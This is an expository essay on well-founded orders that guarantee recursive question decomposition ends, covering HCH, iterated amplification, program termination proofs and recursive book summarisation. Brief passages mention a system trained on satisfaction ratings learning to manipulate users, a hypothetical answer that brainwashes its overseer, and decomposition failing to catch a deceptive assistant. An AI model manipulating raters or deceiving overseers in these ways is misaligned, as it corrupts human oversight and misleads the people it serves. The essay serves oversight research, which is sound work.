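# What makes a subquestion smaller: well-founded orders for breaking down questions in natural language

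## Why recursive question answering needs smaller questions

Recursive question answering is a way of answering a hard question by asking easier ones. A decomposer, which may be a person, a language model or an ordinary program, asks relevant subquestions and uses their answers to work out an answer to the original question. Each subquestion may be answered in the same way.

Suppose a family wants to know whether driving to a wedding is cheaper than taking the train. The decomposer splits this question into what the train costs and what the drive costs. The train fare is on a website, so the first subquestion is primitive, meaning that it can be answered without further subquestions. The decomposer splits the second into the length of the round trip (500 km), the car's fuel use (6 litres per 100 km) and the price of a litre (€1.80). The combining step turns the answers to subquestions into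 an answer to their parent question. Here it multiplies the three answers to get €54 for the drive, then, one level up, compares that with the train fare. The original question and all the subquestions below it form a decomposition tree.

The method does not guarantee that the tree ends, even though this one clearly does. A poor decomposer could have answered "what does the drive cost?" by asking whether driving is cheaper than the train, which leads back to asking what the drive costs. Ruling out such loops requires a sense of "smaller" in which every subquestion is smaller than its parent and questions cannot keep getting smaller forever. Such a sense is easy to find for whole numbers, but it is much less clear what it would be for questions in ordinary language.

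### Supervising work that no one person can judge

Researchers in AI safety took up the method because some tasks lack a practical training signal, a measure of how well a machine-learning system is doing. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. Other tasks are "beyond human scale": one person can neither perform them nor take in enough to judge someone else's performance. Examples in the paper include economic policy and the security of a large computer network. Waiting years to see how the economy did would make training very slow. Training on an easier measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, could produce a system that manipulates users into giving high ratings. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned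 Human Supervision* (2025) starts from the same problem, that no single expert can check all of the work.

Decomposition can get around this problem if two assumptions hold. The first is that people can see the parts of a task they cannot do. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. A person who cannot judge the whole defence can still split the work into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. The second assumption is that people can do the very small tasks at the bottom, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

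The purest form of the idea comes from *Humans Consulting HCH*, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published in January 2016 and reposted on the forum LessWrong as paulfchristiano (2018). In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans consulting HCH", a name that contains itself, as the process does. Rafael Harth pointed out in a comment that HCH is a family of schemes, because the definition doesn't specify who Hugh is or how long he may spend on each question.

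Christiano offered HCH, which nobody can build, as a target and as the best available way to say precisely what a person's "enlightened judgment" would be on a matter too large for that person to think through. The post also describes versions that someone could build, in which a prediction program replaces the perfect copies. The hope was that such a system would be as capable as the program inside it and still follow the person's judgment.

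Iterated amplification is a training method that aims at the same target. Christiano and colleagues begin with a person, H, and a model, X, whose answers are at first random. H takes a question Q, puts a subquestion to X, reads the reply, asks another, and after a fixed number of these writes an answer A. The authors call this combined system, H with several copies of X to consult, Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X). X then trains on the pairs of Q and A until it can give much the same answers by itself, and the next round uses the improved X as the assistant. (To spare the person, a second model learns to imitate H's choices and produces most of the training examples.)

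In the early rounds X is useless, so H answers only what H can unaided. X learns to copy those simple answers. With X handling simple questions, H can answer slightly harder ones, and X learns those too. If all goes well, X ends up approximating a team of copies of H that grows exponentially with the number of rounds. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* describes HCH as the ideal that this procedure approaches.

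This training never builds the whole tree at once. Each round has one step of decomposition, and X answers every subquestion without breaking it down further. Some current systems do build the whole tree. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains agents that, on tasks such as travel planning, hand sub-tasks to new instances of themselves, which can do the same. With such agents, a branch that never ended would keep adding to the computing bill.

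### How the recursion bottoms out

Commenting on Christiano's repost, Richard Kennaway asked how the recursion bottoms out. If Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, the simulated Hugh must do the same, because the simulation is perfect, and so must the Hugh simulated inside that one. If Hugh answers unaided, the machine is never used. And if some copy far down the line does answer unaided, we need to explain what makes it different from the copy above it.

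Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that plenty of strategies fail. If each Hugh passes the question on unchanged, the chain of copies never ends and no copy does any work. Questions can also depend on each other in a ring, where A needs B, B needs C, and C needs A. But Vaniver's reply also resolves Kennaway's dilemma, because the copies of Hugh can be identical if they receive different questions. Vaniver's Hugh answers any question he can and splits any question that is too complicated. Faced with a mathematical conjecture, he might see that he could prove it given three lemmas, and ask for each separately. The copy that receives the first lemma might need three more, and the copy that receives one of those might simply see a proof. To guard against rings, Hugh could pass down the list of questions that led to the current one.

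This strategy may not terminate, and Vaniver was right to say only that it "looks like it will terminate". Nothing in the rule makes a lemma easier than the conjecture it serves, and a mathematician can easily reduce a conjecture to a lemma that is just as hard. Checking the list of earlier questions would also not prevent an endless chain in which every question is new. A child who asks why the sky is blue, and then asks why about each answer, could go on forever without repeating a question.

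Kennaway's next comment supplied the missing condition. Hugh must ask the machine only questions that are "smaller" than the current one "in some well-ordered sense", and do the rest of the work himself. The order needs to be well-founded, meaning that no sequence of ever smaller questions goes on forever. This rules out all the failures above. Hugh cannot pass a question on unchanged, because no question is smaller than itself. Questions A, B and C cannot form a ring, because A would then be smaller than itself. The condition also directly forbids the child's endless chain of fresh questions. Kennaway did not say what the order might be, and neither did anyone else in the thread.

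Christiano reached the same condition in reply to a commenter, cousin_it, who had noticed that more than one machine might fit the definition of HCH, including one whose "universal answer" brainwashes Hugh into giving that same answer. Christiano agreed that if the queries are not well-founded, "HCH isn't uniquely defined even once you specify H", and added that somebody would then have to rule out the bad solutions. The simplest example is a Hugh who passes every question on to the machine and repeats its answer. A machine that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no" would both imitate him perfectly. This concession weakens the post's case for HCH, which it recommends as "easy to specify very precisely", because without well-founded queries the definition can fit many different machines.

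### Whether the copies add anything but speed

Kennaway raised an objection to his own proposal. Even if Hugh asks only smaller questions, he still does all the work. It is therefore unclear what he gains unless the machine simulates him faster than he can think, and even then he only gets the same answer sooner than he would have unaided.

Nobody in the thread responded to this point, but a thought experiment from the research non-profit Ought suggests a reply. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a reader who has 15 minutes to answer a question, with the help of 100 assistants who are copies of the reader. Each assistant also has 15 minutes, but runs so fast that the answers seem to arrive at once. One layer of assistants adds up to about 25 hours of thought. If each assistant also has 100 assistants, the two layers add up to about 2,500 hours, which is more than a working year. A third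 layer brings the total to some 250,000 hours, or well over a century of working years. Hugh would not have reached the same answer by working longer on his own, because he would have died first.

Enough speed therefore changes which questions get answered at all. But a century of work done in 15-minute pieces may be worth less than a century of one person's work, or even a year of it, because someone who thinks about a subject for a year learns along the way, while each copy in the tree has at most 15 minutes to learn anything. Christiano and cousin_it disagreed about this in the same thread. Christiano guessed that ten levels of people, with a day and ten queries each, could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if they could also pass around references to material too long to copy out. He admitted that most people were less optimistic. That tree contains over a billion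 person-days, but cousin_it was unpersuaded, since one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus.

For training, Christiano and colleagues need only the weaker assumption that a person with several copies of X does somewhat better than one copy of X alone, because any improvement gives X something to learn from. The copies need not work efficiently, or even at the same time. In support, they point to human organisations, which often outperform individuals despite office politics that copies of X would not have. This argument by analogy is reasonable, but the evidence since then is mixed. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which delegating subtasks helped with factual and reading-comprehension questions but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks brought out what a conversation was about, but the question of whether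 the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously was lost when the task was split. The paper concludes that it is still an open question which tasks decompose usefully.

### Three things an order might secure

One might want an order on questions to make the recursion stop, to make it define a single answer, or to let training progress from easy questions to hard ones. These three goals are easy to confuse because a good enough order would help with all of them.

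HCH allows unlimited calls to the human, as Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* points out, but a working system has to answer after finitely many. In Ought's example, a person who needs 351 × 5019 can ask for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, then add the results to get 1,761,669. Each of these products has a simpler multiplier than 351, and a person who keeps simplifying soon reaches calculations they can do without help.

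Whether the recursion stops is separate from whether it has a single answer. Imagine a Hugh who, asked for a certain number, puts the same question to the machine, halves the reply and adds one. The recursion never stops, since each copy of Hugh asks again, yet 2 is the only consistent answer. Conversely, a decomposer who picks subquestions by tossing a coin may stop every time and give a different answer every time. If subquestions are always smaller under a well-founded order, and the decomposer always treats the same question and the same subanswers in the same way, the answers to the smallest questions determine the answers to the next smallest, and so on up, so there is only one solution.

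Training also needs smaller questions. In the process OpenAI describes, the model first learns small subtasks from human demonstrations, then slightly larger tasks that people split into pieces the model can already do, and so on. An order would supply the levels of difficulty, but the levels also have to be close enough together for the model to learn each from the one below. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* warns that if the questions at one level do not break into questions from the level below, progress may halt there. The guide's chess example meets the other two aims but not the training aim. An HCH tree could play perfect chess by giving each possible move to a different copy and searching the game to its end. The search stops because the game does, and it gives every position one correct value. But a trained model has to reproduce the result of that enormous search in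 a moment's computation, and for perfect chess it cannot.

Training can also fail when every round finishes promptly. If H passes each question to X unchanged and copies out the reply, X trains on its own answers and learns nothing. But a model can learn even when a subquestion isn't smaller than the question it came from. One of the hand-written decompositions that Christiano and colleagues used, for finding shortest paths in a network, includes a step that repeats the question it is meant to break down, and their model still learned the task.

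A decomposition can stop, define exactly one answer and be easy to imitate, yet still give the wrong answer. A decomposer who replies "Tuesday" to every question, and never asks a subquestion, meets all three conditions. The family planning its drive to the wedding may forget to ask about parking, and then the total is wrong even though every subquestion gets a true answer. Ought notes that a mistake by the person at the top spoils the whole result, and that a mistake further down can do so too if the people who use that answer are not careful.

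Such mistakes can occur at many points in a deep tree. Suppose each question splits into three subquestions until, four levels down, there are 81 primitive questions. If each primitive question is answered correctly 99 times in 100, independently of the others, and a single error makes the final answer wrong, the final answer is right only about 44 per cent of the time. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this in training. In their experiments, a hand-written program took the person's place, and a second model learned to imitate that program's choices. At each further level of depth, the imitator using the question-answering model X was slightly less accurate than X alone was one level down, because the imitator needed several correct subanswers from X to produce one correct answer.

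## What a well-founded order is and what it guarantees

Kennaway's condition was that Hugh may ask only questions "smaller" than his own, in a sense that rules out endless descent. Mathematicians call a "smaller than" relation on a collection of items well-founded if there is no infinite sequence in which each item is smaller than the one before. The whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on are well-founded under their usual order, because a descent from 100, for example, can take at most 100 steps. The negative whole numbers are not, because the sequence −1, −2, −3 and so on descends forever.

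A well-founded order can leave many pairs of items uncompared. Each subquestion only has to be smaller than the question it helps to answer, so the family planning its drive to the wedding doesn't need to know whether "what does a litre of petrol cost?" is smaller than "what does the train cost?".

### Three equivalent definitions

Mathematicians also define a well-founded order as one in which every non-empty set of items has a minimal element, meaning an item with nothing in the set smaller than it. This rules out endless descent, because the items in an endless descent would form a set with no minimal element. Conversely, if some non-empty set has no minimal element, we can start with any item in it and keep choosing smaller ones forever, which gives an endless descent.

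Under a third definition, an order is well-founded if every item can be given a rank so that smaller items have lower ranks. Whole numbers are often enough, but some orders need ordinals, which continue past the whole numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on come ω, ω+1, ω+2 and eventually ω·2, and later ω². The first step down from ω can land on any whole number, however large, but the descent from there must end.

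We need infinite ordinals when we can't put a limit on the size of a job in advance. One example is the question "Does any letter in this archive mention the flood?" A question about n particular letters can have rank n − 1, since a decomposer can split off one letter at a time until one is left. But the archive might hold any number of letters, so the original question has to rank above all of these. Its rank is ω, the smallest ordinal greater than every finite number.

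We can rank every item in a well-founded order by giving it the lowest ordinal above the ranks of everything smaller than it. In the wedding example, the train fare, the distance, the fuel use and the petrol price get rank 0, the cost of the drive gets 1, and the original question gets 2. If this rule left some items unranked, there would be a minimal item among them. Everything smaller than that item would have a rank, so the rule would give it one too, which is a contradiction. Conversely, if every item has a rank, there can be no endless descent, because ordinals cannot descend forever.

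The same trick of picking a minimal counterexample shows when a decomposer's answers are all right. Suppose a decomposer gets primitive questions right, and gets any other question right whenever all the subanswers are right. If subquestions are always smaller than their parents, then every answer is right. If some answers were wrong, there would be a minimal question that the decomposer gets wrong. Its subquestions are smaller, so their answers are right, which makes its own answer right too, a contradiction. For the same reason there is only one fixed point, meaning an assignment of answers in which each question's answer is the one the decomposer would give, using the assigned answers to that question's subquestions.

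Both guarantees fail without well-foundedness. If Hugh passes every question unchanged to a copy of himself, and every copy does the same, each is right whenever the copy below him is right. But the chain never ends, so the answer can be anything.

### How programmers prove that a loop ends

Programmers have used decreasing quantities in this way since at least June 1949, when Alan Turing spoke at a conference in Cambridge about how to check a large routine. Leroy (2021) reproduces the text in *How can we reason about software?*. Turing's example computes the factorial n! by repeated addition. An outer loop raises a counter r until it reaches n, and an inner loop raises a second counter, s, up to r, starting again each time r goes up. To show that the routine ends, Turing asked the programmer to supply a quantity that must "decrease continually and vanish when the machine stops".

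Turing's quantity was the ordinal (n − r)ω² + (r − s)ω + k, where k is a number from 0 to 6 that marks the current place in the flow diagram. The ordinal with the smaller n − r is smaller, r − s breaks ties, and k breaks any ties that remain. This is called lexicographic order because dictionaries compare words letter by letter in the same way. When the outer loop repeats, k jumps from 1 to 5 and r − s also rises, but the ordinal still gets smaller because n − r drops by one.

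Turing also gave a "less highbrow" version in whole numbers, 2<sup>80</sup>(n − r) + 2<sup>40</sup>(r − s) + k, and remarked that a decreasing quantity could also serve as an upper bound on the running time. But a quantity can prove that a routine ends without giving a useful bound on its running time. For 3!, this one starts above 2<sup>81</sup>, or about 2.4 million billion billion, while the routine needs a few dozen steps at most.

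Eighteen years later, Floyd (1967) made the method general in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*. Floyd attaches a function to each arrow of a program's flowchart, with values in a well-ordered set, meaning a well-founded set in which any two items can be compared. If every command lowers the value, the program must end. In Floyd's words, "we prove termination, a global property of a flowchart, by local arguments". Recursion works the same way, with the value falling from each call to the calls it makes. Similarly, a supervisor of decomposers who could check that each subquestion is smaller than its parent would not need to look at the whole tree to know that the decomposition ends.

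The quantity that falls need not be the obvious one. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, give a loop that runs while x is above 0, each time subtracting y from x and then adding 1 to y. Starting from x = 3 and y = −2, x goes 3, 5, 6, 6, 5, 3, 0. Because x rises before it falls, it cannot serve as the rank, and they prove that no formula of the form ax + by + c can either. But a pair of numbers can, if the first is 1 − y while y is 0 or less and 0 after that, and the second is x. The pairs run (3, 3), (2, 5), (1, 6), (0, 6), (0, 5), (0, 3), each lexicographically smaller than the last. Similarly, a subquestion could be bigger than its parent in one respect and still count as smaller if it has shrunk in a respect that takes priority.

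This only works when the number of components is fixed. Alphabetical order on words of any length is not well-founded, because the sequence b, ab, aab, aaab and so on moves towards the front of the dictionary forever.

### When a question has several subquestions

A loop goes from one state to the next, but a decomposer usually asks several subquestions, each of which may have several more, so the questions form a tree. If subquestions are always smaller, every path down the tree ends. The whole tree is then finite by Kőnig's lemma: an infinite tree in which every node has finitely many children must contain an infinite path.

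The proof builds the path starting from the root, which has infinitely many nodes below it but only finitely many children. At least one child must also have infinitely many nodes below it, since finitely many finite subtrees would add up to a finite tree. The path continues to such a child, where the same argument applies. There is always a next child, so the path is infinite.

A decomposition tree whose subquestions are always smaller has no infinite path, so if each question has finitely many subquestions, the tree must be finite. Without that limit, a question could have infinitely many subquestions whose branches run to depth 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the tree would be infinite even though every path ends. *Eureka* (Wong, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result for a system of language-model agents that does scientific research. The decomposition tree is finite if every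 task has a whole-number complexity rank, every child has a lower rank than its parent, and each task has finitely many children. The paper adds that without some decreasing quantity, telling the system to continue decomposing guarantees nothing, and the system needs a budget or another stopping rule.

The result can still feel wrong, because the number of open questions may grow enormously along the way. The logician Raymond Smullyan described a game in 1979 that works the same way. *Kőnig's Lemma and the Compactness Theorem for Propositional Logic*, a set of course notes, quotes it as an exercise. A box holds finitely many balls, each marked with a positive whole number. On each move, the player takes out one ball and may put in any finite number of balls with lower numbers. The player can replace a ball marked 57 with a billion balls marked 56, but cannot replace a ball marked 1 with anything.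 The player loses when the box is empty.

Suppose the box holds a single ball marked 3. The player swaps it for two 2s, then swaps one of those for three 1s, which leaves 2, 1, 1, 1. The player takes out the 1s in three moves, swaps the last 2 for five 1s, takes those out too, and loses after 11 moves. Choosing a million 1s instead of five would have stretched the game to just over a million moves. *From a ball game to incompleteness* (Singh, 2017) presents the puzzle as a game that the player can prolong for as long as they like but that still ends.

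This follows from Kőnig's lemma, applied to a tree in which each ball's children are the balls that replaced it and the starting balls are children of a common root. The numbers fall along every path, so no path is infinite. Every ball has finitely many children, so the tree is finite. Therefore only finitely many balls ever enter the box, and each can leave only once.

The box works like a decomposer's to-do list, where answering a question means crossing it off and writing down its subquestions. In *Proving Termination with Multiset Orderings*, Dershowitz and Manna (1978) define an order on such lists, treated as multisets, which are sets that can contain the same element more than once. One multiset is smaller than another if you can get it by taking out at least one element and putting in any finite number of elements (possibly none), each smaller than one you took out. For example, taking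 a 3 and the 0 out of {3, 3, 4, 0} gives {3, 4}, and replacing a 3 in the original with two 2s and three 1s gives {3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 4, 0}. Both results are smaller than the original, though the second has twice as many elements. Two multisets of numbers can be compared by writing each from largest to smallest and comparing them lexicographically. Dershowitz and Manna prove, using Kőnig's lemma, that the order on multisets is well-founded exactly when the order on their elements is.

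They illustrate the benefit with a program that empties a railway yard. It picks any train, removes it if it has just one car, and otherwise splits it into two shorter trains. One proof that the yard empties uses the number 2 × (cars) − (trains). A single three-car train scores 5, and each step lowers the score by 1. This proof relies on splitting a train leaving the total number of cars unchanged. The other proof uses the multiset of train lengths, which goes from {3} to {2, 1}, {1, 1, 1}, {1, 1}, {1} and finally the empty multiset, and it doesn't require anything to be conserved. The second proof is a better model for questions, because two subquestions may easily take more work together than anyone expected their parent to take.

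The tree can still be very large. If every question has b subquestions and the tree is d levels deep, it contains 1 + b + b² + … + b<sup>d</sup> questions, or (b<sup>d+1</sup> − 1)/(b − 1). With three subquestions and four levels, that is 121. With five subquestions and 20 levels, it is about 119 trillion, and a system that answered a thousand per second would need nearly 3,800 years. A whole-number rank limits the depth, because a question of rank 20 can have at most 20 levels below it, but a rank of ω sets no limit in advance.

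### Scores that can shrink forever

Scoring each question's difficulty between 0 and 1, and requiring every subquestion to score lower than its parent, doesn't guarantee that the recursion stops. The scores could run 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, falling forever without reaching 0. Li and colleagues accordingly list the usual orders on the rational and real numbers among those that are not well-founded.

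Suppose someone asks whether a burglar alarm sounded during an eight-hour night. A decomposer splits this into one question about the first half of the night and one about the second, then splits each of those the same way, and never stops. If a question's score is proportional to the length of time it covers, every subquestion has half its parent's score. Twenty levels down, each subquestion covers less than three hundredths of a second.

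Requiring a minimum drop fixes this. If no score is below 0 and every subquestion scores at least 0.05 less than its parent, a question that scores 1 can have at most 20 levels below it. In general, a question with score f and minimum drop δ can have at most f/δ levels below it, and rounding f/δ down gives a whole-number rank. On a scale of whole marks from 1 to 10, any drop is at least 1, so the scale needs no separate minimum.

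The decomposer could instead answer any question below some threshold directly. If it stops splitting at periods under a minute, nine rounds of halving are enough for the whole night. Without halving, scores can fall at every step and still never reach the threshold. For example, the scores 1, 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on never get below 1/2.

### Every decomposer that stops has an order

A suitable order exists for any decomposer that always stops, and the proof is easy.

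If a fixed decomposer, one that treats a question the same way wherever it comes up, always finishes, then its subquestions are smaller than the questions they come from in a well-founded order. We can define p as smaller than q if p comes up while the decomposer is answering q, whether directly or several levels down. If this relation were not well-founded, there would be an endless sequence of questions, each of which comes up while the decomposer is answering the one before. The decomposer could not finish any question in the sequence until it had finished the next, so it would never finish the first, which contradicts the assumption that it always finishes.

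This order also has a whole-number rank, which is the number of questions in a question's decomposition tree, counting the question itself. A subquestion's tree is only part of its parent's, so its rank is lower. In the wedding example, the original question has rank 6, the question about the cost of the drive has rank 4, and each primitive question has rank 1.

Bagnara, Mesnard and colleagues (2010), in *The Automatic Synthesis of Linear Ranking Functions*, give the corresponding proof for loops. If a deterministic loop always ends, the number of steps it has left is a quantity that falls at every step. They conclude that ending and having such a quantity are "completely equivalent". The result also holds if the program can choose between finitely many continuations at each step. If it can choose between infinitely many, whole numbers may not be enough. In Smullyan's game, for example, whatever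 whole number you assign to a box with a single ball marked 2, the player can swap the ball for more 1s than that, so the box has to have rank ω.

This leaves Kennaway's condition with little content. If Hugh is a fixed decomposer, Hugh's subquestions are always smaller in some well-founded order exactly when Hugh always stops. Kennaway was right that such an order would make the recursion end. But until somebody specifies the order, the condition only restates what we wanted to know. The proof does supply an order, but we can only use it to certify that Hugh stops once we already know that.

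That order also belongs to one decomposer, and another may need the reverse. Suppose one person answers "How old is Ana?" by asking what year she was born, which they can look up. A second person answers "What year was Ana born?" by asking how old she is, which they can also look up. Each of them always stops when working alone. But if they form a team in which the first handles questions about ages and the second handles questions about years, they will pass the two questions back and forth forever. An order that works for many decomposers therefore has to come from the questions themselves.

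### No general test for stopping

No program can tell whether an arbitrary decomposer will stop, for the same reason that no program can solve the halting problem for all programs.

Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out the usual argument. Suppose some procedure could always tell whether a given program halts on a given input. Use it to write a new program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and asks the procedure whether that program would halt when given its own text. If the procedure's verdict is yes, Contrary loops forever. If it is no, Contrary halts at once. Now give Contrary its own text. It halts exactly if it does not halt, so the procedure cannot exist. (People usually credit this to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that the argument isn't there. Stephen Kleene gave it in 1952, and Martin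 Davis named the halting problem in 1958. They still find qualified credit to Turing reasonable, because the 1936 paper proves the undecidability of a problem that is easy to translate into this one.)

The result also applies to decomposers because a decomposer can simulate any program. Suppose the decomposer is asked what a program will output, given the program's state after n steps. If the program hasn't halted, the decomposer asks the same question about the state after n + 1 steps. This decomposer stops exactly when the program does, so a general test for whether decomposers stop would also be a general test for whether programs halt.

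We can also fail on quite simple cases, such as the 3x + 1 problem, which Bagnara and colleagues mention. Start with any whole number above 1. If it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, triple it and add 1, then repeat until you reach 1. When they wrote, whether this always ends had been an open question for more than 70 years. Suppose a decomposer, asked how many steps 7 takes, asks how many 22 takes and adds one. The chain runs through 22, 11, 34, 17, 52 and so on, and the answer is 16. If the chain always ends, these questions have a well-founded order, and each question's rank can be its own answer, but you would have to solve the problem first to learn that 22 ranks below 7.

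A termination prover can still be useful if it is always right when it gives a verdict and sometimes reports "unknown". In Li and colleagues' system, a language model proposes a decreasing quantity, and a separate program checks it and sends back any errors. The system found verified quantities for 333 of 358 C programs known to terminate, 22 more than the winner of the termination category in a 2026 software-verification competition. The checker matters a great deal. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tested leading models on tasks from the 2025 competition and found that they were often very good at predicting whether a program terminates, but frequently failed to produce a description of an endless run that a verifier would accept.

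If the checker is reliable, the proposal can be a guess. But these checkers work from the program's text, which determines exactly what the program will do next. A person has no such text, and although a language model runs as a program, its billions of numerical weights can't practically be used to prove which subquestions it will ask. So a supervisor of people or models that break down questions has to check the questions themselves.

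### Five requirements for a useful order

To be useful before any subquestions are answered, an order must let someone approve a decomposition and count on it to produce an answer. Such an order must meet five requirements.

1. *No endless descent.* The order must be well-founded. Difficulty scores that can keep halving fail this.
2. *Checkable without answering the questions.* Someone must be able to tell that a subquestion is smaller than its parent without first working out the answers. The order built from a decomposer's own behaviour fails, because you have to run the decomposer to find out what it asks.
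3. *Respected by helpful decompositions.* The subquestions that would really help must come out smaller. Suppose we give every primitive question rank 0 and every other question rank 1. This is well-founded, but it allows only one layer of subquestions, which is too few for most hard questions.
4. *Smallest questions answerable directly.* Suppose we rank questions by how many countries they mention. "Why did prices rise in France, Spain and Italy?" splits neatly into three smaller questions. But "why did prices rise in Spain?" is then as small as a question about a country can get, and few people could answer it without asking anything else.
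5. *Descent short enough to afford.* Chess positions have a well-founded order, but no computer can search the whole tree.

The first and third requirements can conflict, and sometimes they cannot both be met. Floyd noted that some programs cannot be guaranteed to terminate "without a fundamental loss of power", and gave the example of a mechanical search for proofs. A program that tries every possible proof of a statement, shortest first, will eventually find one if there is one, and will otherwise run forever. For a rich enough branch of mathematics, any reliable version that always stops must miss some statements that do have proofs. A decomposer can carry out the same search by checking the one-page proofs, then asking whether there is a proof of two pages or more, then three or more. Any order that ends this chain of questions for every statement will also end some searches that would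 have succeeded.

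## Ordering questions by length, context or type of task

The easiest orders to check are based on properties anyone can see in a question, such as its length, the amount of text it is about, or its type. For example, you can count the words in a question without knowing the answer. These orders work well on some tasks, including most of those in the first experiments on iterated amplification.

### Tasks with a built-in number

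In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five small algorithmic tasks. In each task, the model X receives a large context, such as a map of a network, and answers questions about it. The decomposer H never sees the whole context. H can ask X subquestions. It can also ask primitive questions, which always get a correct answer, such as whether one point in the network connects directly to another.

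| Task | Context | Question | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A rule σ that sends each item to another, with no two going to the same place | Where does x end up after k applications of σ? | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | A list of definitions such as x := 7 or x := f(y, z) | What is the value of x? | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | A function f on strings of six 0s and 1s | What is the sum of f over all strings that match `0**1**`? | 10,000 |
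| Union find | A network in several separate pieces, with one labelled point in each | What is the label in the piece that contains x? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | A network of one-way connections | How far is it from x to y? | 24,000 |

The last column gives the number of times the researchers consulted the hand-written program that stood in for H. The tasks started at size 8 (for example, 8 items to permute). Whenever X matched its training answers at least 85 per cent of the time, the size went up by one, until it reached 64.

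The researchers also trained a model directly on correct answers. Compared with direct training, amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown and used about twice the computation per question. It needed no correct answers except those to primitive questions, whereas direct training used tens of millions. On these tasks, the method met OpenAI's stated goal of matching ordinary training with less information.

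In three of the five tasks, a number falls at every step of the decomposition. Permutation powering is the clearest case. Suppose 64 people each always hand any parcel they receive to the same person, and no two hand to the same one. To find out who has Ana's parcel after 45 passes, H first asks who has it after 22. If the answer is Ben, H asks who would have a parcel 22 passes after Ben had it. If that is Carla, H looks up whom Carla hands parcels to, which accounts for the 45th pass. The number of passes goes 45, 22, 11, 5, 2, 1, so there are five levels below the original question. H knows in advance that the second subquestion will be about 22 passes, though not that it will be about Ben, so a supervisor could approve the decomposition before any answers came back.

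Although the descent is short, the full tree for 45 passes contains 45 lookups if earlier answers aren't stored, as many as following the parcel one pass at a time. Christiano and colleagues point out that none of their five decompositions is efficient as a recursive program. Amplification avoids this work because X learns to answer the 22-pass question without breaking it down.

In wildcard search, each subquestion has one fewer asterisk than the question it came from. H replaces the first asterisk in `0**1**` with a 0 and then with a 1, asks about `00*1**` and `01*1**`, and adds the results. Four levels down, there are 16 strings with no asterisks, and H can look up f for each. Every pattern has six characters, but each replacement halves the number of strings that match.

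Sequential assignments also have an order, but the questions don't show it. The program that generates the tasks puts the variables in a random order, gives the first few constant values (8 out of 64, at full size), and defines each later variable from two earlier ones. Each subquestion is therefore about a variable earlier in the list than the one in the question it came from. But "what is the value of x?" looks the same whether x comes third or sixtieth, and H sees only one definition at a time. H can rely on the order only because whoever made the list followed it. Spreadsheets sometimes contain two cells that depend on each other, and a decomposer reading one cell at a time would loop between them.

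Recursion can take many steps even when a list is properly ordered. Suppose the first eight variables are constants and each later one depends on the two just before it. Working out the 64th by recursion, without storing any answers, means looking up constants about 591 billion times. Working through the list in order from the first variable takes 64 steps.

The shortest-path decomposition has no such order, since one of its questions calls itself, and it needed the most queries to H.

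Christiano and colleagues say that these experiments shed no light on whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. The experiments also provide little evidence about whether real questions have an order. The tasks were chosen so that a program could decompose them, and most included a number that the program could reduce, unlike a question such as "Should we move house?"

### Shrinking the text

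For realistic tasks, the same paper suggests ordering questions by how much context they depend on. For example, a person asked to name the largest risks in a hundred-page design document may be able to break the question down without reading the whole document, by asking about parts of it, then parts of those parts, until each question depends on a single fact. The paper qualifies this with "hopefully" and doesn't test it on real documents.

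*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) breaks the task of summarising a whole novel into summaries of shorter texts. If a text is short enough, a model summarises it directly. Otherwise a fixed program cuts the text into chunks and the model summarises each one. The model then summarises the summaries, and so on until one summary covers the book. The model was a version of GPT-3 that could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words.

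Each summary was usually five to ten times shorter than its input. At a factor of seven, a 300,000-word book shrinks to about 43,000 words, then 6,100, then 870, then 125. If the summaries were as long as the chunks, joining them would give a text as long as the book, and the process would never end. So the combining step also has to shorten the text, which a rule about subquestions alone wouldn't guarantee.

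The people who trained the model wrote summaries or chose the better of two. They compared each summary only with the text given to the model, so they never had to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that having people read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

To test the result, they took 40 popular books published in 2020, none of which the model had seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the others on a scale from 1 to 7. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries got a 6, and over 15 per cent got a 5. The summaries people wrote sometimes got those scores too, but were rated much higher on average. Ratings for whole books were lower than those for any of the separate steps, because mistakes at each level carried over into the next, even in a tree only a few levels deep.

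Some of the mistakes came from splitting the text into chunks. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that the request is for a dance, but the model was given only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. Other information is spread too thinly for any one chunk to capture. For example, resentment between two characters may build through dozens of small slights, none important enough to appear in a chapter summary.

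To reduce the first problem, Wu and colleagues gave the model as many summaries of earlier chunks as would fit. This helped, but it complicates the order. Summarising chunk 9 now requires first summarising chunk 8, which may be just as long, so the text no longer shrinks at every step. We can repair the order by giving each summary a pair of numbers, as Turing did for nested loops. The first is its level in the tree, starting from 0 for chunks of the original book, and the second is its position in the book. Each summary depends only on summaries from the level below or earlier ones at its own level. These all have lexicographically smaller pairs, so the process still ends.

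Models can now read a whole novel at once, so novels no longer need to be split just to fit in the context window. Recursive language models still divide longer inputs, and the model itself decides how.

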